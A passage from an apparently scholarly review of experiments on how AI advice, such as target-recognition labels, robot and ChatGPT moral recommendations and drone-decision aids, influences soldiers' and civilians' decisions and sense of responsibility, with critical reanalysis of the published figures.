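The design allows a check on this, because half the clips were meant to show an armed person. An armed person appeared whenever a cadet fired correctly or held fire incorrectly. That works out to 0.68 × 0.689 + 0.32 × 0.039, or about 48 per cent of clips, in clear footage and about 49 per cent in blurred footage. A slightly uneven distribution of clips among cadets could explain why both figures are just below half.

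The 54 cadets in the first round made 648 decisions, and the 27 in the second made 324. The approximate counts below are calculated from the published figures and reproduce every published percentage. The researchers did not report these counts themselves.

| | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Armed people shot | 304 of 312 (97%) | 145 of 158 (92%) |
| Unarmed people shot | 137 of 336 (41%) | 86 of 166 (52%) |

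The fitted model gives similar figures, although its estimate of the share of armed people shot is a few percentage points lower. On either set of figures, the cadets rarely failed to shoot someone who was armed. Their usual mistake was shooting an unarmed person, which accounted for about a third of all their shots.

The difference matters in practice because Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that AI detection systems should take the cadets' caution into account. A designer who followed that suggestion might build software that encourages people to fire, when these cadets seem to have needed help holding back.

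Most of the unarmed people the cadets shot were holding the camera. The researchers deliberately chose one with an unusual shape because soldiers in real operations encounter objects that are new to both them and their software. Cadets made the correct decision much more often when the person held the phone. In the corresponding case for the phone clips, the model predicts correct decisions 86 per cent of the time in clear footage and 74 per cent in blurred footage.

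The camera clips also change how the main result should be interpreted, because they left labels more room to help. With clear footage of a gun or a phone, cadets were already right 94 per cent of the time, so labels could not do much. But optimists expect vision AI to help a cadet who is about to shoot someone holding a camera. For clear footage of a camera, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 35 per cent with a correct label and 32 per cent with an incorrect one. That estimate assumes that labels had the same effect whether the figure held a rifle or a camera, so a direct count of the shots at correctly labelled cameras would be better evidence. Still, if correct labels had prevented many shootings of people holding cameras, the overall results would have shown it.

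### What the cadets reported

After each clip, cadets said how they felt the label had affected their decision. With clear footage and a correct label, they reported no effect in 51.8 per cent of answers, a positive effect in 29.1 per cent and a negative effect in 19.1 per cent. With clear footage and an incorrect label, they reported a negative effect in 34.2 per cent and a positive effect in 19.4 per cent. Cadets reported an effect more often when the footage was blurred. They then reported a positive effect in 37.7 per cent of answers and a negative effect in 24.5 per cent for correct labels, compared with 22.1 per cent and 45.2 per cent for incorrect labels.

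Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues infer that cadets relied more on the labels when they could see less. The cadets' decisions don't support this, because in the blurred clips they decided no better with correct labels than with incorrect ones. Cadets who reported a negative effect may have meant only that the label was distracting or annoying, and those who reported a positive effect may have been pleased that the label agreed with a decision they had already made. People are also poor judges of what influenced them. Skitka's students, for example, underrated the aid's accuracy but followed it anyway.

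The researchers think the positive answers about incorrect labels came from cadets who had misread the scene in the same way as the label. If so, about a fifth of the incorrect labels reassured someone who was making a mistake. This reassurance would not appear in a count of decisions, but it could matter in the field, where a gunner who feels reassured may stop looking.

Cadets were also very confident. After each clip they could agree, disagree or neither agree nor disagree that they had made the right decision, and most agreed even when they were wrong. Confidence was higher with blurred footage than with clear footage, although accuracy was lower. This may be partly because more of the second group had experience of similar scenarios. The kind of label made little difference to confidence, whereas the random robot raised it by 16 points out of 100 when it agreed with people. But a question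 with three possible answers would not detect most changes of that size, because a cadet who moved from fairly sure to very sure would have agreed both times.

In written comments after the experiment, many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the AI as soon as they noticed a mistake, which resembles algorithm aversion. The researchers go further and state that a cadet who had seen one error mistrusted the system from then on. The comments are evidence of how cadets felt, but they don't establish whether the mistrust changed their behaviour. The existing data could help to answer that question. Because the clips came in random order, the researchers could compare how much the labels influenced cadets before and after each cadet's first incorrect label.

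Cadets may have taken some correct labels for mistakes. A cadet who mistook a camera for a weapon and then saw the correct label would think the software was wrong. The researchers make a similar point to explain why correct labels sometimes received negative ratings. If this happened often, cadets lost trust in the labels when the labels could have saved someone.

### Why the labels made so little difference

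Dobos and colleagues think that the cadets trusted their own eyes. The cadets' comments and high confidence support this, but the blurred round shows that how much people can actually see isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy on the rifle-and-camera clips fell from 61 to 49 per cent when the footage was blurred, no better than chance, and correct labels still did not help. The second round had only 27 cadets, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Even so, the influence of labels seems to depend on how well people think they can see. In the drone experiments, participants who were unsure of their first answer deferred to the robot most often. The Australian cadets were seldom unsure, so they seldom had reason to consult a label.

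The cadets also had plenty of time. Some complained that the clips were too long and that they felt no urgency, and the researchers accept that this may have reduced reliance on the labels. This is plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence for or against it because all the clips were about the same length. Time pressure could instead reduce reliance on the labels if a hurried gunner has no time to read them.

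A warning about errors is unlikely to be enough on its own to stop people deferring to a machine. The briefing covered the limitations of AI-assisted target recognition, but the experiment had no comparison group without it. Skitka's students and the participants in the drone experiments had also heard that their machines could be wrong, and they still deferred to them more often than not.

The frequency of the errors is a more convincing explanation. Skitka's aid was right for 88 per cent of events, whereas the Australian labels were, by design, wrong half the time. If a cadet saw four correct and four incorrect labels in random order, there was a 79 per cent chance that at least one of the first two was wrong, and a 93 per cent chance that at least one of the first three was. Most of the data therefore came from people who had probably already seen the software fail.

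The labels were wrong half the time, so the best response was to ignore them. It is therefore hard to say that the cadets relied on them too little, except perhaps in the first clip or two. The error rate also limits how far the result applies to real systems, because no army would keep one that made so many mistakes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that future experiments set the AI's reliability at 80 per cent and display its confidence in each label.

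They also wonder whether cadets arrived with opinions about military AI from news coverage of Ukraine and Gaza, or about AI in general from reports of chatbots' mistakes. This may be true, but Horowitz and Kahn's survey included people with varied opinions about AI, who still changed their answers in nearly a quarter of the rounds where they received advice.

Cadets may also have disregarded the labels because they were judging intent from behaviour, a possibility the researchers mention but do not develop. The order was to identify hostile intent, and a label such as "camera" or "rifle" names only an object. Cadets wrote that they concentrated on things software would struggle to interpret, such as body language and movement, and that the enemy always behaved in an obviously hostile way. If the figures with cameras approached much as the figures with rifles did, cadets who judged by movement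 would have shot both, regardless of the label. This would help explain the high number of shots at people with cameras, although the camera's odd shape may be enough to explain it.

The result may not hold for other kinds of advice. A label leaves the gunner to decide what the object means. Software that displayed "hostile intent" or "hold fire" would address the question his orders require him to answer, and the experiment provides no evidence about how people would respond to such advice.

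### How the design differs from the drone experiments

Dobos and colleagues say it would be too hasty to conclude that such tools will have no effect in real battles. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues more boldly conclude that some of the ethical worry about vision AI is unwarranted or at least premature. They also write that nobody had yet tested whether people change their behaviour in response to AI labels, which is true only in a narrow sense. Psychologists had been testing combat-identification aids for more than 20 years, and advice had a very large effect in the drone experiments, which appeared in the same year as the Australian trials.

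On the assumptions used earlier to work out how many correct answers the students gave up, they finished with the right identification about 91 per cent of the time when the robot happened to be right and about 34 per cent when it was wrong. That gap is 57 percentage points, while the gap between correct and incorrect labels in the Australian experiment was less than one point. The Australian figure has a wide margin of error, but even the upper end of it is far below 57 points.

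| | Australian experiment | Drone experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 81 officer cadets | 135 students and 423 online volunteers |
| Evidence | Film of a person, on screen until the decision | A symbol visible for 0.65 seconds, then gone |
| Form of advice | A word on the screen | A machine's stated opinion, given twice |
| Timing of advice | Before the participant had answered | After the participant had answered |
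| Accuracy of advice | Right half the time | No better than chance |
| Could participants notice errors? | Often | No |
| Warning | Briefing on the limits of target recognition | The robot said it could make mistakes |
| Main measure | Correct decisions under each kind of label | Changes of answer after a disagreement |

The advice was equally worthless in both experiments, so its accuracy can't explain why the students followed it and the cadets did not. But the cadets had a better chance of noticing bad advice, because they could compare the label with the object on the screen. The students could only compare the robot's advice with a fading memory, and they never learned which was right.

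The timing of the advice may also have mattered. The robot contradicted people to their faces after they had answered, then repeated its view before they fired. A label that appears with the scene doesn't challenge anyone's answer, and a cadet could leave it unread. But people who have already answered may want to defend their answer, which should have made the students harder to sway. The two designs also measure different things. The Australian researchers never asked for a decision before showing the label, so they could not count reversals, and a few cadets who followed the labels would be hard to detect among many who did not.

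The choice of participants is probably part of the explanation. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment switched to an AI's wrong answer only about 8 per cent of the time, less than half as often as young civilians. An effect that small could easily have gone undetected in the Australian experiment. But military training probably doesn't account for most of the 57-point gap, because the civilians in the aircraft experiment were also swayed much less than the people in the drone experiments.

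Whether people can see the evidence themselves seems more important. If so, a label could have no effect on the judgement of an analyst watching a live feed but still influence a commander who reads it in a report without seeing the footage. Researchers could test this with the Australian films by stopping the clip before cadets decide, or by giving them only the label and a colleague's description. The labels would also need to be right at least 80 per cent of the time, so that ignoring them would lead to more mistakes.

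## Experiments on weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested advice about values in *Robots in the moral loop*, whereas the drone, aircraft and checkpoint experiments tested advice about facts. The researchers told 62 US military cadets roughly how many people would die under each of five options, asked them to choose between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives, and then gave them advice. About half the cadets changed their answers.

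That is a striking contrast with the Australian cadets, who could check the advice they received against the film.

### A choice between five death tolls

The American cadets, aged 19 on average, were taking a course in military strategy. For three months they worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly gave 41 of them a humanoid robot as the assistant and 21 a human being. After the final simulation, each cadet read about an imaginary war and chose one of these options:

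| Option | Who dies | Total deaths (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, a minority of the civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balanced share of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, a minority of the soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

The cadets answered once without advice. They then read a recommendation from their assistant to minimise total deaths, which meant choosing option 5, and answered again. Finally, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, which meant choosing option 1, and they answered a third time.

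Before receiving any advice, 61 per cent of the cadets chose one of the three compromises. The average initial answer was 2.20 in the human-advised group and 2.35 in the robot-advised group, closer to sparing the civilians than to sparing the soldiers. Many cadets also had legal and moral grounds to resist the advice to minimise total deaths. A commander who deliberately attacked civilians would break the rule of distinction, however many lives he saved overall.

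### How the answers changed

After the advice to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers (20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human). The median answer moved from 2 to 3. About half of these changes were a single step along the scale, judging by the published test statistics. After the advice to minimise civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again, and six others changed theirs for the first time. All 34 moved towards protecting civilians.

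The published counts can be combined to show where everyone ended up.

| Path through the three answers | Cadets |
|---|---|
| Never changed | 26 |
| Changed after the total-deaths advice, then returned to the original answer | 16 |
| Changed after the total-deaths advice, but ended more protective of civilians than at the start | 13 |
| Changed only after the civilian-deaths advice, and ended more protective of civilians | 6 |
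| Ended readier to sacrifice civilians than at the start | 1 |

Tossell and colleagues point out that 14 of the 30 cadets who changed their answers early on never returned to their original ones. They describe these cadets as integrating the new advice into a lasting change of stance. But 13 of the 14 finished more protective of civilians than they had started, so at most one kept any of the advice to minimise total deaths.

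The researchers also describe a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after going along with advice. This might be true of the 16 who returned to their original answers, although they did so only after the assistant recommended moving in that direction. It can't explain the 19 who ended up past their original answers, on the side the latest advice favoured.

There may be a simpler explanation for some of those 19. Options 1 and 2 both lead to about 6 million deaths, so a cadet who began at option 2 could switch to option 1 and spare the remaining civilians without increasing the total. The cadet may not have noticed this until the assistant brought up civilian deaths.

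### The reasons cadets gave

The cadets' explanations changed along with the advice. After the total-deaths advice, 29 cadets appealed to saving the most lives, compared with 17 after the civilian-deaths advice. Appeals to protecting civilians rose from 20 to 35, and mentions of a soldier's duty to bear the risks of war rose from 9 to 18. Some cadets accepted part of the advice, including one who took the next best option because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

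Several cadets denied that the robot had any standing to give moral advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought the robot probably had decent information behind its suggestion but did not completely trust its moral reasoning. Among the cadets with a human adviser, one called him an idiot and another couldn't remember who he was, but none questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning.

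Tossell and colleagues infer that cadets processed the robot's advice more analytically and the human's more socially, but the counts give this little support. After the total-deaths advice, 49 per cent of the cadets advised by the robot appealed to saving the most lives, compared with 43 per cent of those advised by the human. The researchers also report that significantly fewer cadets mentioned trusting the adviser after it changed its recommendation, but the number fell only from 11 to 6, which is too small a change to be significant on the test they used.

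A few cadets may have misread the options. One claimed to have minimised total deaths "while also placing the burden on the warfighters", but no option did both.

### Persuasion, a reminder or compliance

Tossell and colleagues had no comparison group of cadets who answered the question again without advice, so some of the 30 might have changed their answers anyway. But second thoughts alone are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because they would have changed answers in both directions, and a steady drift in one direction would not have reversed when the advice did. The advice almost certainly affected the answers, but it is hard to know how, or by how much.

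The advice may have persuaded the cadets that a different trade-off was right. It may instead have reminded them of something they already cared about. They could see the total for each option from the start, so the advice gave them no new facts, but it may have made them look at the totals again. Or they may have complied, giving the answer that the assistant or the researchers seemed to want. The cadets were students in a military course, and one wrote of following the assistant's "request".

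These possibilities would affect a real commander differently. A reminder about civilians in a nearby house could improve his decision without changing his values. If software persuaded him that soldiers' and civilians' deaths count equally, he might carry that belief into later strikes. If he were only complying, his answer would depend on who seemed to be asking, and he might approve a strike he still thought was wrong.

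The speed of the second change is some evidence that the adviser had not deeply persuaded people. Someone convinced that total deaths matter most would have had little reason to abandon that view as soon as the same adviser recommended the opposite. However, fewer than 8 per cent of the explanations openly deferred to the adviser, which Tossell and colleagues take as evidence against unthinking obedience. This evidence is weak, because people often don't know what influenced them and may not want to admit it when they do.

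Every cadet also received the total-deaths advice before the civilian-deaths advice. The civilian-deaths advice may have had more influence because cadets found it morally better, or because it came last. Tossell and colleagues sensibly recommend that software present competing values together, but they did not test this, since they presented the two kinds of advice one after the other.

A better experiment would ask some cadets again without advice and show others a neutral note that option 5 has the lowest total. It would reverse the order of the advice for half the participants and ask everyone again a few weeks later. It would also include people who had only just met the assistant, because the original experiment doesn't show whether the cadets' three months with it mattered.

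### Moral advice from ChatGPT

Researchers outside the military have run larger experiments, some of which avoid these problems. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They put the question in several ways in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it.

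The researchers then showed its answers to Americans who each judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger. Each participant read randomly assigned advice for or against the sacrifice and made only one judgement, so nobody had an earlier answer to defend.

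In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) returned to the footbridge dilemma with new participants, surveyed in May 2023. This time, half saw ChatGPT's argument along with its recommendation, and half saw only the recommendation. In both experiments, some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others read the same words attributed to "a moral advisor".

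| Advice on the footbridge | Thought pushing was right, if advised to push | Thought pushing was right, if advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument (2022) | 63% | 25% |
| Moral advisor, with argument (2022) | 72% | 17% |
| ChatGPT, with argument (2023) | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument (2023) | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument (2023) | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument (2023) | 78% | 19% |

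The majority view depended on the advice in every row, and removing the argument from the advice made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful choice and find reasons for it afterwards. Participants who followed ChatGPT rated its advice as more plausible than those who followed identical advice from the moral advisor, even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. The plausibility ratings fit this explanation, but the researchers did not measure whether advice relieved distress.

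Compliance would also explain the results, because someone who reads a single recommendation in a five-minute online survey may take it as a hint about the expected answer. A reminder is a less plausible explanation here than in the cadets' case, because the question already includes the fact that five people will die if nobody acts.

The effect was probably smaller among people in general than the table suggests. In the earlier experiment, Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 participants, because the rest could not correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. Those 767 had presumably paid more attention to the advice than the people who were excluded.

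That experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about the cadets' explanations. When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without advice, 80 per cent said yes. But the judgements they said they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike beforehand, so many participants must have been mistaken about how they would have judged without advice.

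By May 2023 ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem, but a model that recognises a famous puzzle may still judge less familiar cases inconsistently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test this by taking everyday conflicts from an online forum and rewording them, retelling them from other points of view or adding small persuasive cues, without changing the underlying conflict.

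### Advice to follow a rule and advice to count lives

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, included the control group that the earlier studies lacked. In the first of its four studies, 1,168 people, most of them German students, considered nine dilemmas. Some received no advice, and the others received short, reasoned advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert. For each dilemma, the advice was randomly either deontological, appealing to a moral rule such as the ban on killing, or utilitarian, appealing to the best overall outcome.

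Rule-based advice multiplied the odds of a rule-based choice by 1.75 when it came from the AI and by 1.78 when it came from the human. Outcome-based advice barely changed those odds, with odds ratios of 0.98 for the AI and 1.09 for the human. By Wolff's estimates, a typical participant facing a typical dilemma would make the rule-based choice about 42 per cent of the time without advice and 56 per cent of the time with rule-based advice from the AI.

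That effect is much smaller than the one in the footbridge dilemma. Participants' choices matched the advice about 55 per cent of the time, but because the advice was random, they would have matched it half the time even if participants had ignored it. Wolff classed two of the eight dilemmas in the final analysis as non-moral, such as whether to take a train or a bus, so the odds ratios do not describe only life-and-death choices. Wolff left out war dilemmas in case Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given participants strong opinions about them.

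In Wolff's fourth study, people decided, received advice and decided again, as the cadets did. When the advice opposed their original choice, they switched in 13.1 per cent of cases if the adviser was an AI and 16.7 per cent if it was a human. In the footbridge dilemma, they switched in 10 of 31 cases after first choosing to push, but in only 5 of 103 after first choosing not to.

The footbridge figures don't by themselves show that rule-based advice is more persuasive, because different people received each kind of opposing advice. Those who had decided to push held the minority view and may have been less sure of it. Wolff's analysis of people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 has the same problem. It covers only cases where the advice opposed the original choice, so the large differences it finds may mostly reflect people's starting positions. The first study is better evidence that rule-based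 advice has more influence, because it used random assignment.

Even so, outcome-based advice can clearly influence people's judgements. About half the cadets changed their answers after the advice based on total deaths, and most people whom ChatGPT advised to push the stranger approved of doing so. Wolff suggests that giving reasons for a sacrifice may backfire by drawing attention to the harm, but Krügel and colleagues found no such effect when they compared advice with and without an argument.

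The available options may explain part of the difference between Wolff's participants and the cadets. A cadet who was somewhat inclined to save more lives could move one step, from option 2 to option 3, and still save some of the civilians, whereas someone on the footbridge can only push the stranger or leave him alone. Emotions may also matter. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice influenced many decisions about as much as an expert's, but had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions. Horror at pushing someone to his death is such an emotion, although it did not stop the advice from influencing participants in the ChatGPT experiments.

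### Whether the change lasts

If people merely comply with advice, its influence should fade once the adviser is gone. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, one instructed to reason from moral rules and the other from outcomes. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

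Counting how often someone refuses to cause harm would not show whether that person respects moral rules or simply puts little weight on the benefits. Lyu and colleagues separated the two by using pairs of similar dilemmas. In one of each pair, the harm brings a greater good, so rules and outcomes conflict. In the other, the harm does not bring enough good to justify it, so rules and outcomes both count against it. If C is the share of conflicting cases in which a person rejects the harm, and A is the share in which she rejects it when rules and outcomes agree, the standard formulas are:

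outcome score = A − C

rule score = C / (1 − outcome score)

Suppose she rejects the harm in 9 of the 10 cases where rules and outcomes agree and 5 of the 10 where they conflict. Her outcome score is 0.4 and her rule score is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If she later rejects only 3 of the 10 conflicting cases and still rejects 9 of the others, her outcome score rises to 0.6 but her rule score falls only to 0.75. She now gives more weight to outcomes, while her respect for rules has changed relatively little.

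Talking to the rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, and talking to the outcome-based one raised their outcome scores. Right after the conversations, the two groups' rule scores differed by 0.90 standard deviations and their outcome scores by 0.98. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The gap in rule scores had shrunk by about two-fifths, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight.

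The researchers conclude that people internalised the chatbots' arguments and were not just complying. The chatbot was absent from the final session, which makes compliance less likely. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered their answers and wanted to be consistent. New dilemmas in the final session would have been a stronger test.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that never used a chatbot. Compared with that group, the outcome-based chatbot raised people's outcome scores by 0.67 standard deviations, further evidence that advice to count lives has more than a little effect. Lyu and colleagues also estimate that, in a follow-up task on proposed laws, the rule-based chatbot reduced support for new policies, including one on interrogating terrorists, by strengthening people's attachment to rules. This estimate is less certain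 than the effect on the dilemmas because it depends on a statistical model of how the change came about.

These chatbots may have had more influence than Wolff's written advice because people could talk with them. Participants in the first experiment averaged about 49 exchanges each and could raise objections. A commander who reads one line of advice before a strike has no such discussion, though a commander who consults the same software daily for a year might have far more exchanges than the participants did.

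### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as human advisers. After the total-deaths advice, 48.8 per cent of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their answers, compared with 47.6 per cent of the 21 advised by the human. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points either way, so the robot could have been far more persuasive than the human or far less. An experiment of this size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference were nearly 40 points or more.

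To show that the two advisers were equally influential, researchers would have to set the largest difference they would consider unimportant and show that the true difference is smaller. Tossell and colleagues planned such a test, with a limit of 0.75 points on the five-point scale, but report no result from it. Both groups also read the same advice, and at least one cadet had forgotten who the adviser was, so some cadets may have responded to the advice without thinking about its source.

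The larger studies are more informative. Wolff's odds ratios for rule-based advice from the AI and the human were almost equal. In the 2022 footbridge experiment, advice changed the share of participants who approved of pushing by 38 percentage points when they knew it came from ChatGPT and by 55 points when it seemed to come from a moral advisor. The difference between these effects was just short of statistical significance. The moral advisor also had the larger effect in both comparisons in the 2023 experiment. These results suggest that AI advice on moral questions has about as much influence as human advice, or perhaps slightly less.

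People's stated opinions would suggest a much bigger difference. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies with 2,604 participants, who were averse to moral advice from AI, especially when it was utilitarian. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human adviser. Some of this wariness may fade when people read the advice. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes a study of everyday ethical questions in which 72 per cent of people did not prefer an AI's answer before seeing one. The figure was 53 per cent among people who had read both an AI's answer and a human ethicist's and been told which was which.

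*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain how people can distrust an AI and still rely on it. Participants considered human experts more morally trustworthy but AI more capable, and they accepted the AI's recommendations more often. A commander with the same attitude might accept a program's estimate of deaths but make the moral decision himself. That is harder when the recommendation already contains a moral judgement. Minimising total deaths, for example, is the right goal only if a soldier's death and a civilian's death count equally, a moral judgement that can be mistaken for arithmetic. One cadet explained a change of answer by correctly pointing out that the new option had the lowest total, but did not mention whether the dead would be soldiers or civilians.

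## Experiments on responsibility and the sense of agency

The experiments on labels, robots and chatbots mostly recorded what people decided, so they could easily have missed moral buffering that did not change those decisions. Other researchers have asked people how responsible they feel, or tried to infer this from how people perceive time. They have usually found that people feel less responsible when an AI is involved, though in one series of experiments people felt more responsible with an AI partner than with a human one.

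### Belgian cadets at a radar screen

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) asked 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. Each cadet saw a grid representing a radar display. Pale grey cells were groups of ten allied troops, and in two-thirds of the trials one white cell was an enemy. An enemy left alone would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but could also kill allies within five cells, with a probability that fell from 50 per cent next to the enemy to 10 per cent five cells away.

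In a third of the trials there was no enemy, and in another third the enemy was far from any allies, so the right choice was obvious. The researchers intended the rest to be morally hard. For example, if 20 allies each had a 30 per cent risk of dying in an attack, attacking would kill six on average, while holding fire would lead to five deaths, so holding fire would be slightly better. With ten allies at the same risk, an attack would kill three on average, so attacking would be better. All the potential victims were soldiers on the cadet's own side, so the task did not test how anyone weighs civilian lives.

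The cadets worked with three levels of support. The basic display let them highlight the danger area around the enemy. Another version added a gauge of the risk to allies, and a third added a recommendation to attack or hold fire, based on which choice had the lower expected losses. After each block of 45 trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

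| | Basic display | With risk gauge | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated responsibility | 84 | 72 | 59 |
| Choices with the lowest expected losses | 94.1% | 92.6% | 95.8% |

Cadets rated their responsibility about 25 points lower with the recommendation than with the basic display, and 12 points lower with the gauge, which recommended nothing. Their ratings were still well towards the "entirely responsible" end of the scale. They gave only one rating for each block, and most trials in a block had an obvious answer, so the ratings may reveal little about how they felt when allies might die. If software does part of the work, a lower rating may also describe that accurately rather than indicate relief from guilt.

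The researchers had expected more attacks as support increased, but they found no significant change. However, the attack rate is a poor measure of whether the cadets followed the advice. The hard trials used 15 combinations of risk and number of allies. Attacking would minimise losses in seven of them and holding fire in another seven, with one tie. Cadets who followed every recommendation would therefore have attacked about half the time, as would cadets who ignored the system and calculated the losses themselves. The cadets attacked in 54 per cent of the hard trials.

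A more useful measure is how often cadets chose the option with the lowest expected losses. They did so 3.3 percentage points more often with the recommendation than with the gauge, though neither differed significantly from the basic display. Cadets were right about 99 per cent of the time in the easy trials, so most of that gap probably came from the hard ones, where it would be about 10 points. The recommendation seems to have helped. But the system was never wrong, so the pilot could not have revealed carelessness, because a cadet who had stopped caring and pressed whatever the system recommended would have had a perfect score.

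Salatino's group then tested the idea in a larger study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Cadets again played drone operators and weighed the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. One type of trial was morally hard, and two types posed no moral problem. The cadets worked without AI in one block, with an "aggressive" AI in another and with a "conservative" AI in a third. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the hard trials, and they reported less responsibility with either AI than without one.

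The cadets felt less responsible with both the conservative AI and the one that encouraged attacks. Moral buffering is supposed to ease guilt about killing, so one might expect it mainly with the latter. A conservative AI gives someone little excuse for firing, although it could ease their guilt about deaths that result from holding back. The cadets may also have seen the decision as shared, whatever the AI recommended.

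### Judging the time between an action and its effect

People may not know how responsible they feel, or may not want to admit it. Salatino and colleagues therefore also measured the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Their method relies on "intentional binding", the tendency of people to judge the time between an action and its effect as shorter when they act deliberately than when they are passive.

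In the pilot, a tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after the cadet confirmed his choice, and he estimated the delay. The average delay was meant to be 500 milliseconds, so the score was

binding = 500 − average judged delay

The cadets underestimated a half-second delay by 119 milliseconds in the hard trials, compared with 147 and 146 in the two types of easy trial. Researchers usually interpret a larger underestimate as a stronger sense of agency. By that interpretation, the cadets felt less agency when the decision was hard. The level of support made no significant difference.

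The 2025 study found the opposite, a stronger implicit sense of agency in the hard trials. Salatino and colleagues had predicted this for the pilot too, because earlier research had linked moral situations with a stronger sense of agency. When the prediction failed, they suggested that people distance themselves from actions that may turn out badly. They also admitted that their program did not guarantee the same mix of delays in each type of trial. If long delays were more common in the hard trials, the binding scores there would be too low. But if each cadet saw the delays in a different random order, much of that imbalance should have averaged out, so the flaw may not explain the result. It is also awkward that the researchers had an explanation for a change in either direction.

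In the 2025 study, the cadets' implicit agency was higher in hard trials than in easy ones, while their stated responsibility was lower with AI than without it. These results come from different comparisons, so they do not contradict each other. A cadet can feel that hard decisions are more his own than easy ones, and also that all of them are less his own when an AI is helping.

The two measures conflict more directly in the pilot, where more support lowered stated responsibility but left binding much the same. Salatino and colleagues suggest that a stated rating is a considered judgement that draws on social cues and context, and that the two measures may depend on different mental processes. This is plausible for advice, because a cadet who has received a recommendation still presses the key himself. He may feel fully in control of the keypress while thinking that the software shares responsibility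 for the result. The three levels of support may also have been too similar to affect binding. In a 2012 flight simulation study, Berberian and colleagues found that binding did weaken as automation increased.

Salatino and colleagues consider the interval a valid measure and prefer it to ratings, which people can adjust to make themselves look good. But psychologists disagree about whether it reflects agency in particular or a more general tendency to perceive causes and effects as close together. A simpler problem is that cadets in the pilot timed a tone, so even if binding measures agency perfectly, it measured their agency over the tone. They never learned how many allies had died, and the allies were only cells on a grid.

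### An AI partner compared with a human one

People might feel less responsible with any adviser, so researchers need to compare AI advisers with human ones to isolate the effect of the machine. Schelble and colleagues (2026) did this for ethically hard decisions and found that people reported less stress and less responsibility with an AI adviser than with a human one. People also thought the AI advisers performed worse, so deference to a superior expert is unlikely to explain why they felt less responsible. The lower stress fits the idea of a moral buffer, but people may also find it less awkward to overrule a machine than a colleague.

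Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the reverse in four online experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a team that processed bank loans, made up of either two people or a person and an AI. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake but did not establish which member was to blame. Participants used sliders to assign responsibility to themselves or an employee in the story, or to the other team member. A higher score meant more responsibility for the human.

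| Whose responsibility, and for what | Partner was an AI | Partner was a human |
|---|---|---|
| Own, discriminatory lending (first experiment) | 48 | 41 |
| Own, loans that clients could not repay | 59 | 48 |
| Own, discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | 56 | 45 |
| An employee's, falsified client finances | 65 | 51 |
| An employee's, wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
| An employee's, discriminatory lending | 64 | 55 |

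People consistently accepted more of the responsibility themselves when they could have blamed a machine. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people consider an AI less autonomous than a human colleague. In their second experiment, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of an average 12.2-point effect in a statistical model. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit their earlier answers.

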